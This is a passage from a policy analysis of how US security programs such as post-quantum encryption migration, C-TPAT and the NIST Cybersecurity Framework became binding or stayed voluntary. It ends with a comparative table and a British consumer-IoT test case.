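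The scope of the duty still depends on how the rule defines "covered." The duty could reach many thousands of companies if the term means every firm that holds sensitive federal information, but would reach far fewer if it means only firms that run federal systems. The defense certification program took almost two years to get from a proposed rule to its first contracts. At that speed, this clause would appear in contracts near the end of 2028 and leave suppliers about two years to comply.

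Vendors of encryption products are less able to delay adding quantum-resistant encryption, whatever the contractor rule ends up covering. An agency that must use ML-KEM on a system by 2030 can't keep a product that lacks it. Under Vought's memo, agencies "should" also include quantum-resistant encryption in their requirements for products on CISA's list, which restores the January 2025 purchasing rule as advice.

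The order creates no right to sue an agency that misses a deadline, so only OMB's oversight and the yearly budget process can enforce its deadlines. An agency head who falls behind may have to explain the delay to OMB but faces no fine.

### NIST's October 2026 guidance

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published on October 27, sets out how the old cryptographic methods will lose approval. An agency may still use a "deprecated" method at its own risk, but may not use a "disallowed" one.

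The November 2024 draft of NIST IR 8547 would have deprecated only the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic-curve encryption after 2030, then disallowed every version after 2035. The final report deprecates them at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*) and keeps the 2035 cutoff. This closes off an easy way to delay the work. Under the draft, an agency could have moved from a short RSA key to a longer one and kept full approval until 2035, even though a large quantum computer would break both.

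NIST also allows hybrid key establishment, which combines an old method and a new one so that an attacker has to break both. This takes more computing power but protects data if researchers find a flaw in the new method's mathematics. Coker quotes the report's warning that the federal deadlines "leave little margin".

The guidance binds agencies because Vought's memo requires their plans to follow it. A company has to follow it only if a contract requires encryption that meets NIST's standards.

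### Cost and capacity

In July 2024 the White House estimated that the migration would cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars between 2025 and 2035, or about $650 million a year for the whole government. The figure leaves out national security systems, for which defense and intelligence agencies are preparing classified estimates. It also predates the 2030 and 2031 deadlines, which move much of the spending into fewer years.

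The Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act of 2022 asked for an estimate of the cost of migration but provided no money for it, and the 2026 order depends on whatever funds are available. Congress was more specific about research in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which authorized about $153 million a year for quantum programs. But an authorization only permits later funding, and that law required no agency to change its encryption. Agencies have to pay for migration from their regular budgets, one year at a time. Vought's memo requires each agency's plan to estimate the money and staff needed, and makes the agency's finance chief responsible for getting that estimate into the yearly budget request. The fiscal year 2028 request will be the first good sign of whether the administration is funding the work its deadlines require.

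Testing could constrain agencies more than money does. NIST's last 30 validations before January 2026 took an average of 348 days, not counting the time vendors first spend at an outside laboratory. Products with the new algorithms were still waiting for validation during 2026. The order tells NIST to speed up the process by December 19, but NIST has lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. NIST did cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, which is some reason for optimism. Still, slow validation could cause agencies to miss the 2030 deadline even if they do everything asked of them.

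### The findings of November and December 2026

On November 30, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published four papers on lattice encryption, with results that one of its unreleased models had found. Three supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which raised the question of whether the systems that agencies were adopting could also be broken. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its initial assessment that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue the migration. NIST announced on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

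US officials did call for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography that week, but their reason was a different set of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the two were separate. The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not order organizations to move faster.

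These developments create opposite risks. Waiting is more dangerous if current encryption is weaker than people thought, but moving everything to one new method is more dangerous if attacks on lattices keep improving. Vought's memo had already asked agencies for "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it, which is a sensible precaution against both. The order also helps because it requires compliance with whichever quantum-resistant standards apply and does not name ML-KEM or ML-DSA, so NIST could replace a broken algorithm without a new order.

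The December warning also makes this case a slightly less clear-cut example of acting on a forecast, but the act, the deadlines and the instructions to agencies all came before it.

### What private companies can still decline

A bank, hospital or water utility that doesn't sell to the government has no general federal duty to adopt quantum-resistant encryption. The order directs the agencies responsible for each critical sector to help owners write migration plans. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) uses the words "assist and encourage". A House bill, H.R. 3259, would have NIST promote voluntary adoption and offer grants to high-risk organizations.

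Some large companies are ahead of the government. Google set itself a 2029 target in March 2026, Cloudflare did the same in April, and Coker also lists 2029 for Microsoft. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Meta have begun putting NIST's algorithms into their products. The federal order came after Google's and Cloudflare's targets, so it can't have caused them, though companies had known since 2022 that the government intended to move. They also had their own reasons, since their customers' traffic is worth harvesting too.

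Binding the government first could do the most for everyone else in post-quantum cryptography. Vendors seldom want to maintain one product for federal buyers and a less secure one for the rest, so a small bank may get the new encryption in a routine update from its cloud provider. The government used its purchasing in a similar way to spread earlier encryption standards. This approach works much less well for equipment that stays in place for decades, such as the controllers in water plants.

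Foreign buyers also push companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography. In September 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries warned that organizations that delay could lose access to public contracts. France's agency has said that from 2027 it will stop certifying security products that lack quantum-resistant encryption. A company that sells in several countries has to plan for the earliest deadline, even if American law never requires it to switch.

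### Record of dates

| | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | December 2016 (NIST's call for proposals) |
| Statute first covered it | December 21, 2022 (federal agencies only) |
| First enforceable duty | January 23, 2026 at the earliest, for some Agriculture Department suppliers; January 1, 2027 for new purchases for national security systems; none yet for contractors in general |
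| Status in December 2026 | Binding on federal agencies, with deadlines in 2030, 2031 and 2035; proposed contractor rule due December 19, 2026; voluntary for most private companies |

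## Programs that stayed voluntary

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), launched in November 2001, and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, published in February 2014, remained voluntary for private companies even after Congress wrote them into law. C-TPAT members get easier customs clearance, while companies that use the framework get no direct reward. The framework was created because a bill on cybersecurity standards failed in the Senate in 2012.

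### How importers join C-TPAT

After September 11, customs officials feared that terrorists could hide a weapon in a shipping container. Most of the factories, warehouses and trucks that handle a container are in other countries, beyond the reach of American regulators. But American importers choose their suppliers, so the Customs Service, now part of U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), asked importers to demand better security from those suppliers. The effort began with seven large companies.

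The United States Statutes at Large prints the 2006 port security act, which fixed the current procedure:

1. **Application.** The company assesses the weak points in its supply chain, adopts measures that meet CBP's criteria and signs an agreement with CBP.
2. **Certification.** CBP reviews the documents and runs a background check, if possible within 90 days. The company enters Tier 1.
3. **Validation.** CBP staff visit sites in the company's supply chain, including foreign ones, normally within a year. An importer that meets the criteria moves to Tier 2, and one that exceeds them can reach Tier 3.
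4. **Revalidation.** CBP repeats the check at least every four years.

The criteria cover subjects such as container seals, staff screening and computer security. Importers must also ensure that their business partners belong to C-TPAT or meet its criteria, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017), so the program puts pressure on suppliers that never applied to it.

CBP's targeting system gives every arriving shipment a risk score, and membership lowers it. The act caps the reduction for Tier 1 members at 20 percent of the high-risk threshold. If that threshold were 100, a shipment scoring 115 could drop to 95 and probably avoid an examination, while one scoring 130 would still be high-risk at 110. Members also get dedicated truck lanes at the land borders, priority when officers do examine their cargo, and smaller penalties for filing some data late. Tier 3 importers can apply for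 some liability protection.

The value of these benefits depends on how much a company ships. USITC, the federal trade agency, reported that *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey* (Diop and Hartman, 2007) put an importer's yearly cost at more than $30,000, and was unsure whether the benefits were worth that much. Suppose CBP examines 5 percent of a nonmember's containers and 1 percent of a member's, and each examination costs the importer $1,000 in fees and delay. An importer of 1,000 containers a year would save $40,000 on examinations by joining, but an importer of 100 would save only $4,000.

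### What the 2006 act left voluntary

President Bush signed the port security act on October 13, 2006, nine days after he signed the law that bound chemical plants. The port act authorized C-TPAT as a "voluntary government-private sector program". A member that fails to meet the program's criteria can lose its benefits, and CBP must suspend or expel one that knowingly gives false information. Members can appeal either decision. The act sets no fine for failing to meet the criteria, and a company that leaves can keep importing.

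Congress was willing to compel importers in other ways. The same act told DHS to write minimum standards for securing containers. When DHS did not, a 2007 law required a high-security seal on every container bound for the United States from October 2008, unless DHS issued a rule by April 1 of that year. DHS missed the deadline, so the requirement took effect. Congress did not include this kind of automatic default in the 2022 incident reporting law. A rule also requires importers to send CBP data about their cargo before a ship is loaded.

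An inspector at an American port can check a seal or a data filing, but not how a foreign factory screens its guards. This probably explains much of why Congress required some measures and left others to C-TPAT. CBP also had little need for a new penalty, because it already decides which cargo to examine.

### Benefits and security gains

C-TPAT had 11,490 members in September 2016 and almost 11,000 in August 2025. Its members accounted for just over half of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023. Membership has stayed high even though CBP has had trouble showing that members get the benefits it promises.

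CBP's benefits guide told companies that Tier 3 members' cargo was nine times less likely to undergo a security examination than nonmembers'. In 2017 GAO checked CBP's own data for 2011 to 2015 and found that members' shipments did not consistently have fewer examinations or shorter waits. The finding surprised CBP officials, who rechecked the data and found errors. GAO concluded that nobody could tell how much members benefited.

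Members' opinions are also mixed. About 20 years into the program, 51 percent of surveyed members said that the benefits outweighed the costs, up from 33 percent earlier, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT members see benefits but seek improvements, study finds*. A survey of members would leave out companies that had quit in disappointment. Companies that see no net benefit may stay because their customers expect membership.

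The security gains are harder still to measure. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) found that 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, most often drug smuggling. That was about 1 percent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, although members account for half the trade. Express parcel carriers were involved in 81 percent of all incidents. If no member incidents involved those carriers, members' share of the remaining incidents would be about 5 percent. CBP's count also left out incidents that its field offices found or that members reported. Because CBP examines members less, it has fewer chances to detect incidents involving them.

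CBP's guidance called for an analysis after every incident involving a member, but staff carried out only 35 analyses. One air carrier had an incident in September 2021 and 37 more before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP readmitted the carrier in April 2024, and it had another 76 incidents by the end of September 2024.

The 2006 act places its firmest duties on CBP, which has neglected several of them. CBP must review the security criteria every year, but its first update came in 2020. It must also have a five-year plan with measurable goals, but it last published one in 2004. DHS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations.

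### The Senate bill of 2012

The White House sent Congress a cybersecurity package in May 2011, according to its *Statement by the Press Secretary on Cybersecurity Legislation Vote* (2012). In February 2012, Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a bill with binding standards. It would have covered only the most critical systems and let owners choose how to meet its performance requirements, according to a summary from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Owners would have had to certify compliance every year or submit to an outside assessment. Those who did neither, or who left violations unfixed, could have faced civil penalties, according to Mondaq (2012).

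The sponsors did not have 60 votes for their original bill, so in July 2012 they replaced it with the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, which made the standards voluntary. A council of federal agencies would adopt practices that industry had helped to write, and companies that followed them would get some protection from lawsuits after an attack. The Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill, arguing that the government would be too involved in creating the standards, according to Congressional Digest.

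On August 2 the motion to end debate failed, 52 to 46. Two weeks later a virus erased 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and that fall attackers disrupted the websites of at least nine large American banks. Supporters cited both attacks when the Senate voted again on November 14, but the motion got 51 votes, one fewer than in August.

The debate in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) shows several reasons for the opposition. Republicans complained that they could not offer amendments, and John McCain said the bill could move forward if the Senate agreed to vote on five. Charles Grassley pointed to the backlog in the chemical security program, on which DHS had spent nearly $500 million. This was a fair criticism of DHS but a weaker argument against a bill that was voluntary for companies.

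Opponents also had reason to doubt that the standards would stay voluntary, because the bill would have let agencies that already regulated an industry's security make them mandatory. The Chamber was therefore more consistent than its critics acknowledged. It opposed giving a federal body a say over company security under either version of the bill, and it supported legislation to help companies share information.

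### From executive order to framework

President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on February 12, 2013, directing NIST to write a voluntary framework with industry within a year. As Lieberman had warned in the November debate, only Congress could protect companies from lawsuits, so the order had to rely on companies finding the framework useful.

NIST published the framework exactly a year later. It lists about 100 results that a security program should achieve, grouped under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST added a sixth, govern, in 2024. A company describes its current practice, chooses a target and plans how to close the gap. For example, a hospital might find that it has no complete list of the devices on its network, decide to make one by the end of the year, and postpone a more expensive improvement. Nobody certifies the result. The framework is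 separate from the 110 NIST requirements that bind defense contractors.

Obama's order also told agencies to consider whether their existing security rules were adequate. In May 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, announced that those rules were adequate when combined with voluntary cooperation. The EPA, one of the agencies involved, tried nine years later to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems.

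A law enacted on December 18, 2014, codified NIST's role. It calls for voluntary standards, gives no agency new power to regulate, and bars agencies from using what companies tell NIST during this work to regulate them. On May 11, 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required the heads of federal agencies to use NIST's cybersecurity framework for their own systems, but did not require companies to use it. In 2020 GAO found that most of the agencies responsible for critical industries still had no way to tell how many companies used it.

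### Indirect legal force

Governments and insurers have since attached consequences to the framework in several ways:

- **Regulators.** TSA's first pipeline directive measured critical operators against guidelines that included most of the framework. A January 2021 law tells the federal health department to consider, when it penalizes a hospital or health insurer over data security, whether the organization had followed recognized practices such as the framework for the previous year.
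- **States.** Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company has a defense against some data breach lawsuits if its written security program reasonably conforms to the framework or another listed standard. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of that year protects companies only from punitive damages.
- **Courts.** A company sued for negligence after a breach usually has to show that it took reasonable care. Either side can cite the framework as evidence, but ignoring it isn't automatically negligent.
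- **Insurers.** Applicants for cyber insurance answer questions about many of the controls that the framework recommends, and a false answer can cost them their coverage. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois manufacturer that had wrongly stated that it used multifactor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation.

The state laws give companies part of what the 2012 bill would have, a legal reward for choosing to follow a standard. They also make the framework matter more to companies that don't follow it, because a competitor may have a defense that they lack.

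Critics can reasonably say that all this makes "voluntary" misleading. That is at least partly true for critical pipeline operators because of TSA's directive, but a retailer in Ohio can openly reject the framework without breaking any law. The retailer may pay nothing for that choice beyond a higher insurance premium unless hackers break in. A court will then ask whether its security was reasonable, as it would have without the framework.

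The same objection applies to C-TPAT, whose members get relief from examinations that the government itself imposes. If CBP examined outsiders' cargo much more often to push them to join, the difference would work like a fine. CBP's data are too poor to show whether outsiders face a heavy burden. Some other benefits also require membership, including a Food and Drug Administration program for importers. Early access to AI models for trusted partners could create a similar gap between insiders and outsiders.

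### Why neither program became compulsory

Benefits explain why companies joined C-TPAT better than they explain why companies adopted the framework. CBP controlled the border, so it could offer importers something they wanted, which gave them a reason to accept inspections that the law didn't require. *Shift cost of port security from government to private industry, study says* (2010) summarizes research that starts from the premise that the benefits of joining must offset the cost of meeting the guidelines. The framework spread before most of its legal rewards existed, so those rewards can't explain why companies first adopted it. Companies could adopt as much of it as they liked, which kept the cost low.

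The lack of a triggering incident could also explain why C-TPAT stayed voluntary. No attack on the United States is known to have arrived in a shipping container, and drug seizures have not led to a campaign to make membership compulsory. This explanation doesn't fit the framework, because Colonial Pipeline and many other companies suffered serious attacks after 2014. In March 2023, the White House's national cybersecurity strategy said that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". Officials responded with rules for particular industries but left the framework itself voluntary.

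Organized opposition best explains why the framework stayed voluntary. Sponsors of a binding Senate proposal dropped its binding part because they lacked the votes. Five Democrats also voted against ending debate in November, so the Chamber was not the only obstacle. Opposition explains little about C-TPAT, which no one seriously tried to make compulsory. Shippers and foreign governments did resist a separate 2007 requirement to scan every container before it leaves for the United States, and DHS has repeatedly postponed that requirement.

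### Record of dates

| | C-TPAT | NIST Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | November 2001 | February 12, 2014 (ordered a year earlier) |
| Statute first covered it | October 13, 2006 | December 18, 2014 |
| First enforceable duty | None to join; a separate duty to seal containers from October 15, 2008 | None for companies in general; May 28, 2021 for critical pipeline operators, through TSA's guidelines |
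| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary for most companies; required for federal agencies since May 11, 2017 |

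## Which conditions predict that a program becomes binding

A program becomes binding in stages. Congress or an agency has to adopt a duty, someone has to be able to enforce it, and the duty has to survive later budgets and changes of government. A condition that helps at one stage can be useless or harmful at the next, so each stage needs its own explanation.

The eight cases contain ten programs. The water row in the table refers to a minimum security standard, because utilities have had to assess their own risks since 2003.

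| Program | Triggering incident | Standing authority | Who is covered | Money and staff | Industry position | Expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric grid | 2003 blackout | No | Everyone who uses, owns or runs the bulk power system | Charges on electricity users | For | None | Binding since 2007 |
| Chemical plants | September 11 attacks | Doubtful | Sites that DHS rated high-risk | Yearly budget, long backlog | Against in 2002, for by 2005 | Yes | Binding from 2007, lapsed in 2023 |
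| Pipelines | Colonial, 2021 | Yes | About 100 operators that TSA chose | Too few staff | Against | Yearly renewal | Binding since 2021 |
| Water systems | Attacks of 2026 | Disputed | Not settled | No dedicated money | Against EPA's 2023 memorandum | None | No minimum standard |
| Threat sharing | Sony, 2014 | No | Nobody has to share | Small federal system | For | Yes | Voluntary; legal protection lapsed twice |
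| Incident reporting | SolarWinds and Colonial | No | Left to a later rule | CISA lost a third of its staff | Wanted a narrower rule | None | Law since 2022, no duty yet |
| Defense contractors | Theft of Navy data, 2018 | Yes, as buyer | Firms with protected information | Too few assessors | Against outside assessments | None | Security rules binding; outside assessments suspended |
| Post-quantum encryption | None | Yes, over agencies | Agencies' most important systems | No dedicated money | Little opposition | None | Binds agencies, few companies |
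| Importers (C-TPAT) | September 11 attacks | Partial | Members only | Customs staff | For | None | Voluntary since 2001 |
| NIST framework | Attacks on Saudi Aramco and banks, 2012 | Scattered | Nobody in general | NIST's budget | Against the 2012 bill | None | Voluntary since 2014 |

### From incident to duty

The delays below run from the incident to the statute, and from the incident to the first date on which a company could have been penalized. For the grid, the statute came 725 days (about 24 months) after the blackout. The first standards became enforceable 679 days later, which was 1,404 days (about 46 months) after the blackout.

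| Duty | Incident | Statute | First enforceable duty | Months to statute | Months to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline directive | May 7, 2021 | Already in place | May 28, 2021 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Water risk assessments | September 11, 2001 | June 12, 2002 | March 31, 2003 | 9 | 19 |
| Contractors' security scores | June 8, 2018 | December 20, 2019 | November 30, 2020 | 18 | 30 |
| Grid standards | August 14, 2003 | August 8, 2005 | June 18, 2007 | 24 | 46 |
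| Chemical plant standards | September 11, 2001 | October 4, 2006 | June 8, 2007 | 61 | 69 |
| Incident reporting | May 7, 2021 | March 15, 2022 | None by December 5, 2026 | 10 | 67 so far |
| Threat sharing | November 24, 2014 | December 18, 2015 | None | 13 | None |
| Importers (C-TPAT) | September 11, 2001 | October 13, 2006 | None | 61 | None |

Two incidents appear more than once in the table, so different legal routes can be compared for an incident of the same size. After the Colonial shutdown, TSA used its existing authority to bind pipeline operators in 21 days. Congress also responded, but it had to pass a law and then wait for CISA to write a rule, and after 67 months that duty still does not exist. The September 11 attacks were far deadlier than any other incident in the table, yet chemical plants had no duty for almost six years and importers never had to join C-TPAT.

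Existing legal authority explains the speed of the fastest program much better than it explains the order of the others. The Defense Department could already set contract terms, but it took 30 months to make contractors score themselves. Water utilities had to assess their risks within 19 months, even though this required a new act of Congress. Less demanding duties are easier to pass, and this one only required utilities to study their own weaknesses.

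Scale also confounds the Colonial comparison. TSA wrote to about 100 large companies, while CISA's proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, and a rule that broad would take longer under any law. TSA had also left its authority unused for almost 20 years, so authority seems to determine only how quickly an agency can act once an incident gives it a motive.

A law that takes Congress longer to pass can also take the agency less time to put into effect. The chemical law took 61 months to pass and 8 more to bind anyone. The incident reporting law passed 10 months after the Colonial Pipeline attack but still has no final rule almost 57 months later. Congress probably passed it faster by leaving the definitions to CISA.

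### Triggering incidents

Incidents alone are a poor predictor. Nine of the ten programs had one, but only four of those nine led to a security duty that is or was binding on companies. The 2012 Senate bill lost a vote even after the attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks.

Political scientists call these incidents focusing events, meaning sudden disasters that draw public and official attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see when attention leads to policy. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the book list the factors in its "political model" as media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many groups mobilize, and attitudes toward existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, according to the slides, because there is more politics around earthquakes. A hurricane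 can do as much damage as an earthquake but lead to less debate about policy.

That distinction fits the security cases well. By 2003 the electricity industry had spent five years supporting draft bills for mandatory standards, so the blackout strengthened people who already knew what they wanted. The water attacks of 2026 reached at least 12 states, but the sector and its regulator still disagreed about who should write the rules. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* describes a later book (2006), which argues that officials learn from disasters as they gain experience of earlier ones. By that account, each water attack could make the next one more likely to produce a law.

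However, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that information overload, misinformation and polarization have weakened the effect of focusing events. The weak response to the water attacks is consistent with this, but an agency without clear authority would also be likely to respond weakly. A weak response to another pipeline attack would favor the first explanation, because TSA could still act within weeks if it chose to.

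### Industry position and the threat of law

In none of these cases did Congress impose a security standard on an industry whose main trade groups were united against it. Grid companies and chemical makers supported the laws that bound them by the time those laws passed. Opposition helped stop the 2012 bill and EPA's 2023 memorandum. Pipeline operators and defense contractors did end up with duties they disliked, but agencies imposed those duties using existing powers.

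This raises the question of why a company would do voluntarily what it could lobby against. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model self-regulation as a way to forestall a law. The paper is about pollution, and its game has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize and lobby for a law. If they do, the companies lobby back, and the outcome sets the mandatory level.
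3. Companies sell their products at whatever cost the rules now impose.

Consumers fight only if the law they expect is worth more to them than the voluntary cleanup, after they subtract the cost of lobbying and organizing. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to them, lobbying would cost 2 and getting organized would cost 3. A fight would leave them with 5, so companies can prevent it by offering a voluntary cleanup worth 5, half of what the law would provide. (In the full model, voluntary action also changes the law that would result, which the example ignores.)

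The size of the organizing cost therefore decides what companies do:

- If it rises to 8 or more, a fight leaves consumers with nothing, and companies can safely do nothing.
- In the middle range, companies do just enough to keep consumers out of politics.
- If it falls to zero, companies would have to offer 8, and some would rather fight the law than pay that much.

The middle range is wider when companies can coordinate, for example through a trade association, because each company would otherwise leave the effort to its rivals. In this model, an incident matters because it makes organizing easier. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, for example, drivers already understood why pipeline security mattered.

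Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this with state data on 17 toxic chemicals, whose releases fell 40 percent between 1987 and 1992 although no law required it. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of members per resident in two conservation groups. People who care about the environment may avoid polluted states, so they predicted membership from factors such as education and voting and used the prediction in place of the actual figures. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of output.

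The evidence supports the theory's claim that a threat makes companies clean up, but not its other claim, that cleaning up prevents laws. Group membership could also reflect workers or managers who wanted less pollution. The result fits with the earlier finding that Responsible Care members did no better than other chemical companies, since companies can respond to a threat without joining a program. The paper notes a claim that Union Carbide had used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

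The model best explains the early years of a program. Utilities formed their reliability council in 1968 after Congress had considered creating one, and the chemical industry wrote a security code while bills were pending. The model explains less well why both industries later asked for binding rules. It assumes that all companies are identical, so it leaves out what a real company can gain from a law that makes careless rivals pay costs it already bears. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a senior executive at the aluminum company Alcoa who supported mandatory climate legislation and wanted it to give credit for emissions Alcoa had already cut. The chemical industry asked for the same kind of credit in 2005. A voluntary program can therefore delay a law at first and later give companies a reason to lobby for one.

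A related claim is that self-regulation works if the threat of law is credible. *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance, using American factories and plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement. According to Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, companies followed through more because regulators watched them than because regulators threatened them.

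*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, another paper by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The effect appeared only among facilities with clean records. Regulators also watched the self-policing facilities less, so some events may have gone unnoticed.

These results suggest that voluntary programs are most helpful to the companies with the least need for them. A binding rule therefore becomes more likely over time, because any industry-wide survey will keep finding companies that ignored the program.

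### Coverage, money and staff

Once a law has passed, the best predictor of how soon it takes effect is whether someone has already decided who must comply and what they must do. The grid law covered a defined group, and the industry had already written most of the standards. TSA named the operators it covered in its directive. The chemical law left the list of facilities to DHS but required the department to issue an interim rule within six months, a deadline it narrowly missed. CISA had a longer deadline, a much larger group to define and no power to issue an interim rule.

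A complete definition can also fail, as it did when power companies could decide that they owned nothing critical. A duty with such a definition passes easily and takes effect on time but applies to hardly anyone.

Money and staff matter later than definitions do. TSA imposed binding rules on pipelines within three weeks despite its staff shortage, because issuing an order takes only a few people. Checking compliance takes many more, and the chemical and defense programs both ran into trouble at that stage. A funding shortage therefore predicts whether anyone will check compliance much better than it predicts whether a legal duty begins.

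### What keeps a duty in force

Industry support helped pass several of these laws but did not secure their long-term renewal. The chemical program lapsed and CISA 2015 continues only through short extensions, although businesses wanted both renewed. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State calls these short extensions counterproductive (quoted in The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

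The legal form of the duty better predicts whether it survives. The grid standards rest on a permanent statute, have their own funding, and have lasted more than 19 years. The chemical standards had an expiry date and lasted 16 years. TSA's directives need regular renewal, and the Defense Department suspended outside assessments with a memorandum. Rules that can be adopted quickly are generally the easiest to withdraw, although the chemical program took almost six years to create and still had a weak legal basis.

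A permanent statute keeps a duty in force only if the agency issues the rule that carries it out. CIRCIA has no expiry date, so one senator can't end it by blocking a renewal, but its reporting requirements bind no one without a final rule. A rule that lasts is also not necessarily a good one. The grid's critical asset rule stayed in force for years after FERC had pointed out what was wrong with it.

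### A test on British consumer devices

A British program offers a separate test of these conditions, which come from the American cases and so ought to fit them. In October 2016 a network of hijacked devices called Mirai, made up largely of cameras and other equipment with weak passwords, overwhelmed major internet services. The British government reviewed the security of consumer devices, published a draft code in March 2018 and issued the final Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security that October. It contained 13 voluntary guidelines for makers of connected products such as doorbells, toys and thermostats. The government already wanted parts of the code to become legally enforceable, as Kim and Kahmann explained.

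DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) justified legislation by pointing out that more than 90 percent of 331 manufacturers lacked an adequate way for researchers to report security flaws. This was good evidence of a problem, but the figure came from a 2018 review, when the voluntary code had barely had time to work, so it was weak evidence that a voluntary approach had failed.

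Later data are more useful. The security firm Copper Horse has counted every year how many manufacturers worldwide publish a way to report flaws. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, give these shares:

| Year | Share with a reporting policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
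| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, before the law passed. Most still had no policy in 2022, so four years of voluntary guidance had helped but was far from solving the problem.

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act received royal assent on December 6, 2022. Its requirements took effect on April 29, 2024, and made parts of three of the 13 guidelines mandatory. Passwords must be unique to each device or set by the user. Manufacturers must publish a contact for reporting flaws, say when they will reply, and state how long they will provide security updates. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) puts the maximum penalty at £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

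The DSIT survey, which ended just before the law took effect, asked 33 manufacturers whether all their products already complied. For the reporting contact, 58 percent said yes, compared with 52 percent for passwords and 27 percent for update periods. Those figures are probably too high, because some of the 394 manufacturers the researchers approached refused to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply. When the researchers checked the public websites of 70 companies, they found a suitable reporting contact at only about a third.

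The conditions from the American cases would have predicted some of this and missed the rest:

| Condition | Situation in Britain | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Mirai, already five years old when the bill appeared | Little momentum | The act passed 74 months after Mirai |
| Standing authority | None, so Parliament had to act | Slow | 90 months from Mirai to the first duty |
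| Coverage | Makers, importers and sellers of consumer connectable products, with rules drawn from the code | Quick start after passage | 17 months from the act to the first duty |
| Industry position | Agreed that baseline rules were needed | Passage | Passed |
| Staff | An existing product regulator | Some real checks | More than 100 products assessed in 2025–26 |
| Expiry date | None | Survival | In force after 31 months |

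As predicted, the law was slow to pass but took effect fairly quickly. The 90-month wait for passage was longer than for any American duty that has taken effect, while the 17 months between passage and the start date fall within the American range of 8 to 22. Industry's position also fits the prediction, but the evidence for it comes from interviews held after the act passed, when manufacturers had less reason to oppose it.

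The incident condition did not predict the British law, because the attack that officials cited, Mirai, was five years old. The government's announcement that it intended to legislate was a better clue, since a British government with a majority can usually pass its own bills. The American cases could not show how much that ability matters, because all of them went through the same Senate.

It is too early to judge enforcement. In its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, the British product regulator OPSS says it checked more than 200 manufacturers' reporting policies that year and was building evidence for future enforcement. Its account of this work mentions advice and corrective action but no fines.

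The effect on manufacturers is also hard to separate from the existing trend. From 2023 to 2025, the share with a reporting policy rose by about 8.3 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace. But Copper Horse enlarged its sample in 2023, which pushed that year's figure down. Measured from 2022, the rise is 4.5 points a year, about the same as before. Copper Horse's sample is also global, so it dilutes any British effect. Panesar and colleagues provide better evidence from three British retailers, where every popular device maker they sampled had a policy in 2025.

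### Limits of the comparison

Ten programs are too few to test six conditions statistically, since almost any pattern could be made to fit. The programs are also not independent. September 11 is the incident for two programs, the Colonial Pipeline attack is the incident for two, and CISA or its parent department ran several. Some conditions also occur together. TSA had clear authority over a small number of large companies, and one case is not enough to tell how much of TSA's speed came from each condition.

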